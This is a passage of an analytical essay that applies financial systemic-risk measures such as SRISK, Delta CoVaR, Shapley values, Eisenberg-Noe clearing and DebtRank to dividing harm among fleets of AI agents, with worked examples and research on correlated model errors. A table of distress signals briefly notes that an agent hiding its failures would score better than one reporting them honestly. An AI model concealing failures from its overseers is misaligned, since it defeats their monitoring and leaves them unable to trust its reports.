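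The system's total is the sum of all positive SRISKs, and each firm's percentage is its share of that total. Brownlees and Engle leave out firms with a surplus because their spare capital probably wouldn't reach the firms that needed it. The percentages are shares of a projected capital shortage, not of the damage to the economy.

A Federal Reserve (2020) research note argues that SRISK is generally too low because its definition of a shortfall lets surpluses in some scenarios offset shortages in others. Suppose the bank in the example loses nothing in half of the crisis scenarios and all its equity in the other half. Its expected loss is still 50% and its SRISK is still 2.6, but its shortages are 0 and 7.2, which average 3.6. Setting negative SRISKs to zero afterwards doesn't fix this.

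### Why these scores do not show cause

All four scores measure co-movement. Conditioning on a bank's bad weeks selects those weeks from the record, which is different from putting the bank into distress and observing what happens. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that Delta CoVaR mixes spillovers from one firm to another with shocks that hit many firms at once. They advise regulators against using it as an explicit target or to set taxes. Brownlees and Engle make no assumption about the direction of causality. Acharya, Engle and Richardson think causality runs both ways, with weak firms causing a crisis that weakens them further.

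One argument still supports treating exposure as contribution. In the model of Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, the wider economy suffers once the banks' total capital falls below a threshold, and the damage grows in proportion to the shortage. Each missing dollar then does the same damage, whichever bank is short and whoever caused the loss, so a bank's own shortage in a crisis is its contribution. The same reasoning could apply to agents when the harm is work left undone. If a group of claims agents stalls and the harm is the number of unpaid claims, each agent's backlog is its part of the harm. The reasoning does not apply to the jammed queue, where an agent can suffer badly while adding almost nothing to the load.

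Delta CoVaR would not necessarily do better there. If the hospital-delivery agent fails only when the server is jammed, its failures are an excellent sign of a jam, as a smoke alarm is of a fire, so its Delta CoVaR could be among the highest. The bookkeeping agent may also fail often for unrelated reasons, which would weaken its correlation with the system and lower its score. Löffler and Raupach find a related problem in simulations of banks that infect one another, where Delta CoVaR tends to assign low risk to the infectious banks.

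AI agents can also act in correlated ways without any contact. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), seven language models each made trading decisions in 64 market scenarios. The analysis removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its underlying value, since that response would tend to correct the price. The remaining behaviour was correlated across models, and more so among the more capable ones. If such models traded in a real market, each could have a high Delta CoVaR even if none had affected another.

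The scores are also hard to check for accuracy. Benoit and colleagues note that nobody can measure a firm's actual contribution to the system's risk, even after the fact, so there is no benchmark for calculating a score's errors.

### What could replace a share price

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same conditional approach to whole fleets of AI agents, judging a fleet's risk by how it behaves in a distressed state. Scoring individual agents would require a signal of each agent's distress, a series of system-wide losses, and enough bad days to estimate the tail of those losses. For banks, share prices provide the first two, but an overseer of agents would have to build both from logs.

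The signal has to be continuous, or at least vary a lot. Suppose we record only whether an agent failed each hour, and it fails in 3% of hours. Its 5% VaR and its median are then both "no failure", so the two conditions in Delta CoVaR are identical and the score is zero, even if the whole system goes down every time the agent fails. MES is less affected because it conditions on the system's bad hours and only averages the agent's record over them.

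| Signal of distress | Why it is plausible | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate: share of an agent's calls that fail or time out | Most software already logs it, minute by minute | Wrong answers that nobody flags as errors; an agent that reports its failures honestly looks worse than one that hides them |
| Queue length: work waiting for the agent, or its average waiting time | It varies continuously and can rise before anything fails | The quality of the work; a crashed agent that has stopped accepting tasks may have an empty queue |
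| Reversals: share of an agent's actions that someone later undoes, such as refunds or code changes | It reflects bad decisions as well as technical faults | Anything that nobody checks or that nobody can undo; reversals may also come days late |
| Losses: money the agent's actions cost | It is closest to the harm itself | Harm to outsiders that never reaches the operator's books, and harm without a price |

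Waiting time is probably the best measure to start with for agents that share a server or a tool. Reversals and losses matter more for agents that approve payments or change code, because these agents can run smoothly while making terrible decisions.

Brownlees and Engle value market prices partly because prices are forward-looking, and none of these signals is. A bank's share price may fall months before the bank fails, whereas an error rate includes only errors that have already occurred. Also, investors outside the bank set its share price, while an agent's operator usually keeps the agent's logs and can decide what counts as an error.

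The system's losses also need a common unit, such as the share of all requests that fail in a minute or the total paid out by mistake in a day. When one agent accounts for much of the total, the system's series should exclude that agent's losses. Otherwise its failures count in both its own losses and the system's, which is enough to create a correlation between them.

SRISK also needs a buffer and a rule for how large it should be. Most individual agents have nothing that resembles capital, but an operator whose agents commit it to payments has reserves and obligations, so SRISK could be calculated for the operator. For a server, spare capacity might serve as the buffer.

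The shortage of bad days may be the most serious obstacle. A log with one entry a minute gives 43,200 observations in 30 days, of which 2,160 are in the worst 5%. Those bad minutes can come from very few independent events. GitHub's August 17 outage lasted more than 450 minutes, so five outages of that length would account for all of them. Waiting for more events creates another problem, because the agents change in the meantime. Adrian and Brunnermeier's minimum of 260 weeks is five years, and an operator may replace the model behind an agent several times in that period.

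Scoring groups makes the shortage of data worse. *On multivariate contribution measures of systemic risk with applications in cryptocurrency market* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies how one asset's risk changes when several others are in distress at once. An overseer could ask how a server behaves when fifteen of its clients are in distress at once, which matters more for the jammed queue than the state of any single client. But if two agents each have a bad hour 5% of the time, independently of each other, their bad hours coincide on average only once every 400 hours.

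An overseer could use Adrian and Brunnermeier's remedy and predict scores from steadier characteristics, such as how many requests an agent sends, which tools it can use and which model it runs on. This combines data from many agents, though it would miss anything unique to one of them.

Unlike with banks, an operator can run copies of agents in a test system and overload it repeatedly until there are enough bad days for the estimate, provided that the test reproduces the real loads and the real links between the agents. The operator can also replace a single agent and rerun the same overload, which gives evidence about cause that records of past co-movement cannot provide.

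## Dividing the total harm among the agents

An operator that can rerun an overload with any of its agents switched off can find out how much harm each group of agents would have done. There are several rules for using these results to divide the total harm among individual agents, and they can assign completely different shares from the same results.

Suppose three agents use a service that fails whenever the load on it exceeds 100. A failure causes 100 units of harm, and otherwise there is no harm.

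- In case one, A sends a load of 60, B sends 50 and C sends 10, for a total of 120.
- In case two, each of them sends 60, for a total of 180.

The service fails in both cases. For now, we assume that an agent sends nothing when it is off and that the others behave as before.

### Switching off one agent

An agent's removal score is the harm that would have been prevented if only that agent had been replaced by its baseline, which here is sending nothing. In case one, the load without A is 60 and the service survives, so A scores 100. Without B the load is 70 and the service also survives, so B scores 100 too. Without C the load is still 110 and the service fails, so C scores 0. The rule counts all the harm twice because the failure needed both A and B.

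In case two, any two agents together send 120, which is enough to cause an outage. Removing one agent therefore doesn't prevent the outage, so every agent scores 0, as if the outage had no cause.

The scores can't be used to divide the total harm among the agents, but they correctly measure the effect of removing a single agent. An engineer who can switch off only one agent should know that switching off either A or B prevents the harm in case one, and that switching off just one agent is not enough in case two.

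### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide the gains when people cooperate. Applied to harm, it assigns each agent the amount of harm it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all possible orders of joining.

Three agents can join in six orders. In case one, the service fails once both A and B have joined. A completes the pair in three of the orders and B in the other three, so A and B get 50 each and C gets 0. In case two, the service fails once any two agents have joined. Each agent joins second in two of the six orders, so each gets 33.3. The removal score uses only the orders in which an agent joins last.

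In general, with n agents:

Shapley value of agent i = sum, over all groups S that do not contain i, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here s is the number of agents in S, and v(S) is the harm the agents in S would do without the others. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For agent A in case one, the possible groups are nobody, B alone, C alone, and B and C together, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A adds 100 to the two groups that contain B and nothing to the others, so its share is 100/6 + 100/3 = 50.

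The main argument for this rule is that no other rule satisfies all four of these axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total harm.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same harm to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: an agent that adds no harm to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if a harm is the sum of two harms, each agent's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two.

The argument starts with a harm that occurs only if every member of a certain group is present. Agents outside the group get zero by the dummy axiom, and members get equal shares by symmetry. By efficiency, these shares must add up to the total harm. Any other pattern of harm is a sum of such simple harms, some of them negative, so by additivity each agent's share is the sum of its shares of the simple harms. Case two is a harm of 100 for each of the three pairs, minus 200 for the trio, because with everyone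 present the pairs alone would add up to 300 and the actual harm is 100. A belongs to two pairs and the trio, so it gets 50 + 50 − 66.7 = 33.3.

### Charging by activity

A much simpler rule divides the harm in proportion to the number of requests each agent made. In case one, A gets 60/120 of the harm, or 50, B gets 41.7, and C gets 8.3. In case two, each agent gets 33.3. This rule requires only a count of requests and no reruns.

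Another advantage of proportional division over the Shapley value is that an operator cannot change its share of the harm by splitting its agents. Suppose B's operator in case one replaces B with two agents that send 25 each. The failure now needs A and both new agents, so the Shapley value of each is 33.3 and the operator's share rises from 50 to 66.7. By contrast, if the limit in case two were 50, any single agent could cause the failure, and an operator that split its agent into two of 30 would reduce its share from 33.3 to 16.7.

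The drawback is that an agent's activity may have little to do with the harm it causes. C is assigned 8.3 in case one, though the service would have failed without C, and adding C to a smaller group would never have caused a failure. An agent that deletes a database with one command would be assigned almost nothing, while a busy fraud checker would be assigned a large share for preventing losses. Proportional division is most defensible where each unit of activity does about the same damage, as when many similar agents crowd the same queue.

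### How close an agent came to being decisive

Actual causation is the question of whether one particular event caused another, rather than whether events of that kind tend to cause such outcomes. Formal definitions usually give a yes or no answer, but Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, assign degrees of responsibility. They start from a definition by Halpern and Pearl under which, roughly, an act can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as the outcome would depend on the act after some changes to other things. An act's degree of responsibility is zero if it is not a cause, and otherwise 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of such changes needed to make the outcome depend on the act.

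*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) illustrates this with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

In case one, A and B are already decisive and have degree 1. C has degree 0, because switching off A or B keeps the service running whether or not C acts, so C never becomes decisive. In case two, switching off one other agent makes each remaining agent decisive, so each has degree 1/2. In the jammed queue of 95 agents, if an engineer would have to stop at least 15 to clear it, each agent becomes decisive once 14 others have stopped, and has degree 1/15.

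| Rule | Case one (60, 50, 10) | Case two (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score | 100, 100, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | 50, 50, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Proportional to load | 50, 41.7, 8.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

An agent's degree of responsibility measures how much else would have to change before that agent could change the outcome. The degrees add up to 2 in case one and 1.5 in case two, so they are not shares of a total. They don't measure wrongdoing either, since they fall as more agents join in. For example, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter in a 1001–0 victory a degree of 1/501.

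The measure can also fail to reflect the size of an agent's contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers voters who control blocks of votes and may split them. A voter with a single vote then has degree 1/2 even if another voter on the same side has 1,000, because one change, the larger voter splitting its block evenly, makes the single vote decisive. The same happens to C in case one if A may reduce its load rather than only stop. If A reduces its load to 45, A and B together send 95, so C's 10 overloads the service and C's degree rises from 0 to 1/2. Someone therefore has to decide which changes to count.

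Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. Chockler describes ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Agents on a shared service often face similar uncertainty because they can't see each other's loads. If C's information implied a one-in-five chance that A and B would send between 90 and 100, C's degree of blame would be at least 0.2, even though its responsibility turned out to be zero.

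### Banks, and why size counted for so much

Financial researchers adopted the Shapley value. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2009), in *Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions*, treat a banking system as a portfolio. Each bank's assets depend on one factor that all banks share and one specific to that bank. If the assets fall too far, the bank fails and its creditors lose 55% of what it owes them. The harm of a group of banks is its expected shortfall in the worst 0.2% of outcomes, and the Shapley value divides the whole system's expected shortfall among the banks.

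A bank's share of the risk grew faster than its size. In one invented system, three equal big banks made up 40% of the total size and five equal small ones made up the rest. Each big bank was 11% larger than a small one, but its share of the risk was about 25% greater. When 25 small banks replaced the five, each big bank was between five and six times as large as a small one and had about 18 times the share of the risk. Although the big banks had not changed, the risk assigned to them rose from about 4 to about 6 cents per dollar of the system's size, while the total risk fell slightly.

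*Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proves that, other things equal, a bank's share of the total risk grows more than proportionally with its size. This is because the worst 0.2% of outcomes are enormous losses, and a large bank's failure is more likely to produce one. If a small bank and some others fail together and the loss is extreme, it would also be extreme with a larger bank in the small one's place, but it might not be if a small bank replaced a large one.

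Applying this to AI agents requires checking the theorem's conditions first. The 2009 version assumes that a bank adds no more risk to a larger group than to a smaller one. That is plausible for banks, whose separate risks partly cancel out, but false for the overloaded service, where A adds nothing on its own and 100 once B is there. With a hard limit, the shares depend on which combinations of agents cross it. In case one, A and B therefore have equal shares even though A is 20% larger, and C has no share even though it is a fifth of B's size.

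Size did not fully determine a bank's share of the risk either. Tarashev and colleagues also applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. The largest institution had the largest share, but the one with the fourth-largest share was among the smallest and the least exposed to the common factor. Its share was high because it was comparatively likely to fail. In *Shapley value-based allocation of system-level risk in the Hungarian banking system*, Fáykiss and Hevér (2025) simulated seven banks and found that the large banks' share of the risk exceeded their share of assets when harm meant the worst 0.1% of outcomes. When harm meant the worst 1%, risk shifted towards the banks most likely to fail. An overseer concerned with moderately bad outcomes may therefore rank contributors differently from one concerned only with disasters.

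Removal scores can be much smaller than Shapley values in such systems. In an example with four banks of equal size, Tarashev and colleagues found that removing one bank cut the expected shortfall from 18.4 cents per dollar to 15.3, and removing another instead cut it to 17.6. The removal scores were therefore 3.1 and 0.8, while the Shapley values were about 5.0 and 3.7. Both measures still gave the same ranking. *Assessing Banks' Systemic Risk Contribution* reports that removal scores and Shapley values were highly correlated across nine French banks. If that held for agents, removal scores would be good enough for choosing which ones to inspect. As case two shows, it sometimes won't hold, because agents that can replace one another all score zero.

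### What a smaller group would have done

The Shapley formula requires the harm that each possible group of agents would cause on its own, including groups that never acted without the others. Someone has to estimate the harm for those groups, and the share assigned to each agent depends on how they do it.

Tarashev and colleagues show this with ten banks, five holding 7% of the system each and five holding 13%. They measure harm by the system's 0.1% value at risk, and try two definitions of a smaller group's harm. The first is the group's own value at risk, which is based on the outcomes that are bad for that group. This assigns 34% of the risk to the small banks together and 66% to the large banks. The second is the group's loss in the outcomes that are bad for the whole system. This assigns all the risk to the large banks, because the system's value at risk happens to equal the loss from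 two large banks failing.

A moderate increase in the correlation between the banks makes the system's value at risk equal to the loss from four small banks failing. If the shares are based on the system's bad outcomes, the small banks now get 100% and the large ones nothing. If they are based on each group's own bad outcomes, the split changes only to 28% for the small banks and 72% for the large ones.

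Both versions are Shapley values and satisfy the axioms. If expected shortfall replaces value at risk, the version that holds the system's bad outcomes fixed gives the marginal expected shortfall from the earlier three-agent table, in dollars. Each agent then adds the same loss to every group, so averaging over orders has no effect. Tarashev and colleagues recommend this version for setting premiums for insurance against a systemic event. For measuring contribution, they recommend the version that uses each group's own bad outcomes, because fixing the outcomes leaves out how one bank's presence makes another's more dangerous. But their model has no lending between banks, so a bank's losses do not depend on which other banks are in the group. Bluhm and Krahnen (2014), in *Systemic Risk in an Interconnected Banking System with Endogenous Asset Markets*, use a Shapley-type measure in a simulated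 network of three banks where each bank's losses do depend on which others are in the group.

For agents, the main choice is what the agents outside the group are doing. Here is case one again, with three different assumptions.

| What an agent outside the group does | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sends nothing | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| It sends its usual load: 55 for A, 30 for B, 10 for C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
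| Its work passes to the agents in the group | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

The usual loads total 95. Raising A to its actual 60 brings the total to exactly 100, which the service can handle, while raising B to 50 is enough to crash it. If the work instead passes to whichever agents are present, any agent on its own would receive the full load of 120, so the first to join causes the failure. This assumption is realistic for agents that draw tasks from a common queue.

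Niu and colleagues build their groups in the opposite direction. The vehicles in a group switch to the safest available behaviour, and the others repeat what they actually did. This does not change the Shapley value, because reversing every order gives the same set of orders.

### How much computing it takes

Three agents form 8 groups, counting the empty one, and each further agent doubles the number. Seven banks form 128 groups, 20 banks form about a million, and the 95 agents in the queue form about 4 × 10²⁸, which is too many to rerun an outage for each group.

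The usual solution is to sample random orders of the agents, add the agents one at a time in each order, and average the harm each one adds. With 1,000 orders, A's estimated share in case one has a typical error of 1.6 around the true 50. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. That is feasible for a few agents, and Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* that 1,000 samples were generally enough to divide an event among 20 actions by language-model agents.

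Small shares are harder to estimate accurately. If 95 identical agents divide a harm of 100, each has a true share of 1.05, and 1,000 orders estimate it with a typical error of 0.32, or about 30%. These estimates could require 95,000 simulated outages and still be rather unreliable. If the agents respond randomly, as language models usually do, each simulation adds more noise.

Using what is known about the agents is often better. If the 95 consist of 50 identical agents of one kind, 30 of another and 15 of a third, a group's harm depends only on how many of each kind it contains. That leaves 51 × 31 × 16 = 25,296 different groups, few enough to compute exactly if each simulation is quick. Niu and colleagues also save work by first picking out the agents that could have been responsible, and by using the fact that in some systems an agent's influence fades quickly with distance.

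### Whether the axioms make the shares fair

Tarashev and colleagues list fairness among the method's attractions, by which they mean that B's presence raises A's share by the same amount as A's presence raises B's. In case one, each agent's share would be zero without the other and is 50 with it. Two agents that produce a harm jointly split it equally.

But equal splitting is fair only if nothing else distinguishes the agents. Suppose B had reserved a load of 50, while A had reserved 30 but sent 60. The symmetry axiom still requires equal shares, because A and B add the same harm to every group. A is assigned all 100 only if the baseline is what each agent reserved, and the axioms do not determine which baseline to use.

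Additivity is the hardest of the four to defend as a principle of justice. Applying it to two separate losses from one outage, such as lost sales and lost data, seems harmless, but the argument for the Shapley value also applies it to harms that nobody has experienced, like the −200 for the trio in case two. It is not obvious why a fair division of the harm from a real outage should have to be consistent with a fair division of these hypothetical harms. Additivity also does not ensure that shares computed separately for each service add up to the harm measured for all services together. Suppose one service loses $1,000 on each of five days in 100, and another loses $1,000 on each of five different days. Each has an expected shortfall of $1,000 over its five worst days, and the two together also have an expected shortfall of $1,000, because their bad days never coincide. If an overseer computes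 shares for each service and adds them, they total $2,000, twice the combined figure.

There are two good replies. The practical one is that additivity lets an overseer who is unsure of the facts average the shares over the possibilities, as Tarashev and colleagues do. If the limit in case one is equally likely to be 100 or 115, the shares are 50, 50, 0 with the lower limit and 33.3 each with the higher one, so the averages are 41.7, 41.7 and 16.7. This also seems more reasonable for C, whose share is zero only if the limit is known to be 100. The other reply is that we can do without additivity. Fáykiss and Hevér list a property called strong monotonicity, which implies that an agent's share cannot rise unless the harm it adds to at least one group rises. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this property singles out the Shapley value. It is also easier to explain to an operator, who can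 be sure that making an agent less harmful in every combination will never increase its share.

The objection about imaginary groups seems more serious. A subagent may be unable to act until an orchestrator gives it work, and a retry cannot come before the request it repeats, but the Shapley value gives orderings that break these constraints the same weight as all the others. *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk* (Garratt, Webber and Willison, 2012) makes the same objection about banks, since if two banks hold identical assets, the one with more capital should not fail first.

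Garratt and colleagues therefore weight each order of failure by how likely it is. In their example, three banks hold 45%, 21% and 34% of the system's assets, and a crisis begins when banks with more than half of the assets have failed. Any two banks are enough, as in case two, so the ordinary Shapley value assigns each bank one third. They work out the order of failure for each combination of shocks to domestic and foreign assets. Two of the six orders never happen, and the shares become 38%, 42% and 20%. The smallest bank has the largest share because its mixed assets often make it the second to fail.

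That is more realistic, but not clearly fairer. Garratt and colleagues acknowledge that being very weak tends to lower a bank's score, because a weak bank fails before the crisis threshold. When they add a fourth bank with the least capital for its assets, its share is zero. Agents would present the same problem, because counting only the possible orders favors those that act early. Suppose an outage requires an orchestrator and the two subagents it assigns work to. Each gets a third of the harm if all orders count. If only the possible orders count, the orchestrator always comes first and adds nothing by itself, so it gets none of the harm and the subagents get half each.

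A group may also object that its share exceeds the harm it would have done without the others. Fáykiss and Hevér note that the Shapley value does not rule this out for groups of banks, although no single bank's share exceeds its risk alone when risk is measured by expected shortfall. Emergent harm rules out a similar guarantee for single agents, because by definition none of them would have produced the harm alone. Any rule that divides all of the harm must therefore assign at least one agent more than it would have done by itself.

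## Harm that spreads between agents or comes from a shared model

The overloaded service fails because of its total load, however the agents are linked, but in many other systems the links matter. Contagion is the spread of a failure from one agent to others through the links between them. A common shock is a single event that hits many agents at once because they share a model, a tool or a data source. Both may produce similar logs, with dozens of agents failing within minutes, but different parties are responsible. In contagion, each agent in the chain might have stopped the spread, while the cause of a shared model's failure may lie outside every agent in the log.

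### Who started it and who passed it on

Economists have a standard way to work out who ends up short when firms that owe one another money cannot all pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solve for all the payments at once, because what one firm can pay depends on what it receives from others. They use three rules, which Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi (2017), in *Network models of financial systemic risk*, set out. No firm pays more than it has. A firm's owners keep nothing until it has paid its debts in full. And a firm that cannot pay everyone divides what it has in proportion to its debts. Together they give one equation per firm:

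Payment by firm i = the smaller of (what i owes) and (i's own cash + what i receives from the others)

Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies all the equations, and that under mild conditions there is only one. To find it, one starts by assuming that every firm pays in full, finds which firms would default even then, recalculates with their reduced payments, and repeats until no new firm defaults. *Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2014) points out that this takes at most as many rounds as there are firms.

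Suppose A owes B 10 and has 4, while B owes C 10 and has 3 of its own.

1. If both paid in full, B would have 3 + 10 = 13, which is enough. A has only 4, so A defaults.
2. A pays 4. B now has 3 + 4 = 7, so B defaults too, and pays 7.
3. C receives 7 instead of 10. C owes nothing, so the calculation stops.

C loses 3. It would have lost nothing if A had paid in full or if B had held 3 more. With those two alternatives as the baselines, A and B each have a removal score of 3, so their scores add up to twice C's loss. Each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

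A and B have equal scores but default for different reasons. A defaults even if everyone else pays, which *Optimal Monitoring and Mitigation* calls a first-order default. B defaults only because A did. The round in which each one defaults shows that A started the cascade and B passed it on, but the removal score and the Shapley value do not.

Someone deciding who pays might charge A for the whole loss, unless B had promised to keep a reserve of 6. An overseer might care more about B. Suppose B depends on ten agents like A, each falls short independently on one day in 100, and any one shortfall makes B fail. B then fails on nearly 10 days in 100. Making one of the ten agents perfectly reliable lowers that to almost 9 days, while giving B a reserve that covers one shortfall lowers it to less than one. Drehmann and Tarashev (2013), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*,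 built a score for banks that counts both how much a bank spreads shocks and how vulnerable it is to shocks that others spread.

For AI agents, the debts could be finished tasks. A might owe B ten checked invoices an hour, with B keeping three in reserve. The arithmetic carries over only because a task, like a dollar, can go to just one recipient. In the chain, A is 6 short. B loses the 3 it would have had left over and C loses the other 3, so the losses still total 6. Caccioli and colleagues explain that this conservation of losses is why contagion adds little to the risk of default in the Eisenberg-Noe model. Losses from wrong information are not conserved in this way, because if A sends a false price to B, C and fifty other agents, all of them can suffer the full effect.

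Even with money, the total can grow if failure is costly. Caccioli and colleagues describe a case where a failed firm loses part of what it has, for example because it has to sell assets in a hurry. If half is lost, A pays 2, B has 5 and pays 2.5, and C loses 7.5. An extra 3 would no longer have let B protect C, because B would have had 8, failed anyway and paid 4. Something similar happens when an agent crashes halfway through a job and the finished half is useless.

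### DebtRank

In the Eisenberg-Noe model, nothing spreads until somebody fails to pay. In practice a lender is worse off as soon as its borrower becomes less likely to pay, and an agent that starts making more mistakes can harm the agents that rely on it long before it stops working. Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, designed a score that includes this earlier distress. It works as follows:

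1. The impact of firm i on firm j is what j would lose if i failed, divided by j's capital, with a maximum of 1.
2. Every firm has a distress level from 0 to 1, where 1 means failure. The analyst sets a starting level for the firm under study and 0 for the others.
3. A newly distressed firm raises the distress of each firm exposed to it by its own distress times its impact, up to the maximum of 1.
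4. A firm passes on distress only once. It can suffer more afterwards, but it passes on nothing further.
5. When the spreading stops, the analyst weights each firm's distress by its share of the network's economic value, adds up the results, and subtracts the distress that was there at the start.

In the chain, B would have capital of 3 if everyone paid, so A's impact on B reaches the maximum of 1. If C has capital of 20, B's impact on C is 10/20 = 0.5. A's failure therefore puts B at 1 and C at 0.5. Battiston and colleagues measure a firm's economic value by how much it has lent, so B and C each count for half. A's DebtRank is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and B's is 0.25. By this method C loses 10, half its capital, compared with 3 in the clearing calculation. The loss is larger because DebtRank assumes that creditors recover nothing from a failed firm.

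The fourth rule stops distress from circulating forever, but it can end the process too early. Suppose two agents rely on each other's output, each has an impact of 0.5 on the other, and the first starts at a distress of 0.4. The second goes to 0.2 and passes 0.1 back, so the first ends at 0.5 and the process stops. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) later generalised the method to prevent such underestimates. In their version, the two agents keep passing distress back and forth until they settle at about 0.53 and 0.27. If each stood to lose more than its whole buffer from the other's failure, the distress would grow with every pass until at least one of them failed.

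Battiston and colleagues applied DebtRank to 22 large borrowers from the Federal Reserve's emergency loan programmes. The average score was 0.08 early in the financial crisis and 0.52 at its peak, when many of the 22 could each have put more than 70% of the network's value in distress. The real exposures were confidential, so they substituted shareholdings from the end of 2007 and scaled the impacts up as the firms' market values fell. The calculation kept these links fixed, so the rise comes from the firms' thinner buffers. AI agents could likewise become more dangerous to one another if their operators cut spare capacity, even if the connections between them stayed the same.

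Bardoscia and colleagues found that the network multiplied a small shock to European banks by about three in normal periods and six during the crisis. In the Eisenberg-Noe model, contagion adds little. The results differ mostly because of how much distress each model assumes a firm passes on before it fails. Caccioli and colleagues describe a range of rules for passing on distress between these two extremes. An operator of AI agents could measure directly how errors spread by slightly raising one agent's error rate in a test system and recording what happens to the agents that use its output.

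Extra links don't always protect a network. Caccioli and colleagues report that a stable network of banks can become unstable when each bank spreads the same lending over more borrowers, because the new links form loops. An operator who adds agents to check one another's work might also create loops, but whether errors would grow in them depends on how often the checkers accept a mistake.

Contagion can spread without direct links. If a bank sells an asset in a hurry, the price falls, and other banks that hold the asset lose money. Banks that sell early to reduce their own risk can make a widespread cascade more likely, much as each agent's sensible retries kept the queue jammed. A map of which agents call each other would have shown no links among those 95 agents. To be useful for attribution, such a map has to include the servers, tools and files that the agents share.

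### One cause behind many errors

Now take 100 agents that do not affect one another. Each agent's error has a variance of 1 (variance is the square of volatility), and the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.3 because they all run on the same model. With n such agents:

Variance of the average error = 0.3 + 0.7/n

For 100 agents, this is 0.307. As the fleet grows, the second term shrinks because each agent's own noise averages out, but the first term remains because its cause is shared. We call models "unrelated" if their errors are uncorrelated.

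| Change to the fleet | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| Remove any one agent | 0.307 |
| Remove 50 agents | 0.314 |
| Move one agent to an unrelated model | 0.301 |
| Run two unrelated models, 50 agents on each | 0.157 |
| Run ten unrelated models, 10 agents on each | 0.037 |
| Remove the shared cause | 0.007 |

Removing any one agent raises the variance very slightly because fewer agents are averaged, so every agent has a removal score of about zero. The Shapley value gives each agent a hundredth of the total because the agents are all alike. Those shares add up correctly, but an overseer who read them would conclude that no agent needed further investigation, even though a single cause accounts for about 98% of the variance.

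The shared cause therefore has to be treated as a separate party, and someone has to be responsible for it. In the earlier example, 60 agents run a common model that retries immediately after a certain error. If each agent loses 1 as a result, each loss requires both the developer's flawed model and one operator's decision to run it. The Shapley value splits each loss equally between the two, so the developer is assigned 30 and each operator 0.5. If any careful operator would have run that model, the operators have done no worse than their baseline, and the developer is assigned all 60.

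Sometimes a harm results both from a flaw in a model and from too many agents using that model. Suppose the retries crash the server only when more than 50 agents retry at once. If the 60 agents had been split evenly across three unrelated models, the flaw would have been harmless. No operator could have prevented the crash alone by switching models, since 59 agents would still have been on the flawed one. If a platform made that model the default for all of them, the platform could have prevented the crash, and so could the developer. If 60 operators independently chose the model because it was the best one, it is much less clear that anyone is to blame for so many agents sharing it.

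### Whether different models make different mistakes

Running several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If the correlation between the errors of the two models in the table were 0.2, the variance would be 0.257 instead of 0.157.

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models' errors overlap a lot. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large sets of benchmark results and on CV scoring. Some of the overlap was expected, such as that between two related versions of Meta's Llama. But one model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated link between them, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, as in the trading experiment with seven models. The characteristics in the analysis, including accuracy, explained 34% to 62% of the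 variation in how often models agreed when both were wrong, so a register of who built which model would miss much of the shared risk.

Having models check one another is less useful when they make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote sometimes went against it.

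The questions could partly explain shared errors, because a tempting wrong option might fool models that have nothing else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests this on hard science questions. It takes pairs of answers from two models in which at least one is wrong, and counts how often both models give the same wrong answer. It then compares this with the rate expected from how often the two models are wrong and how the remaining models err on the same questions. The paper reports that estimated differences in how models produce their answers predict how much they fail together, which suggests that tempting questions are not the whole explanation.

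The evidence on confidence is more limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. But it used only 46 questions, and one comparison, based on 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

All of these figures except the CV scores come from tests with a fixed list of answers. An agent that writes code or negotiates a price has many more ways to be wrong, so different agents' errors may coincide less often. But agents that misread an instruction in different ways could still overload the same server. To replace the 0.3 above with a figure for its own fleet, an operator would have to give the agents the same real tasks and record the harm from each error.

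### A fleet with both problems

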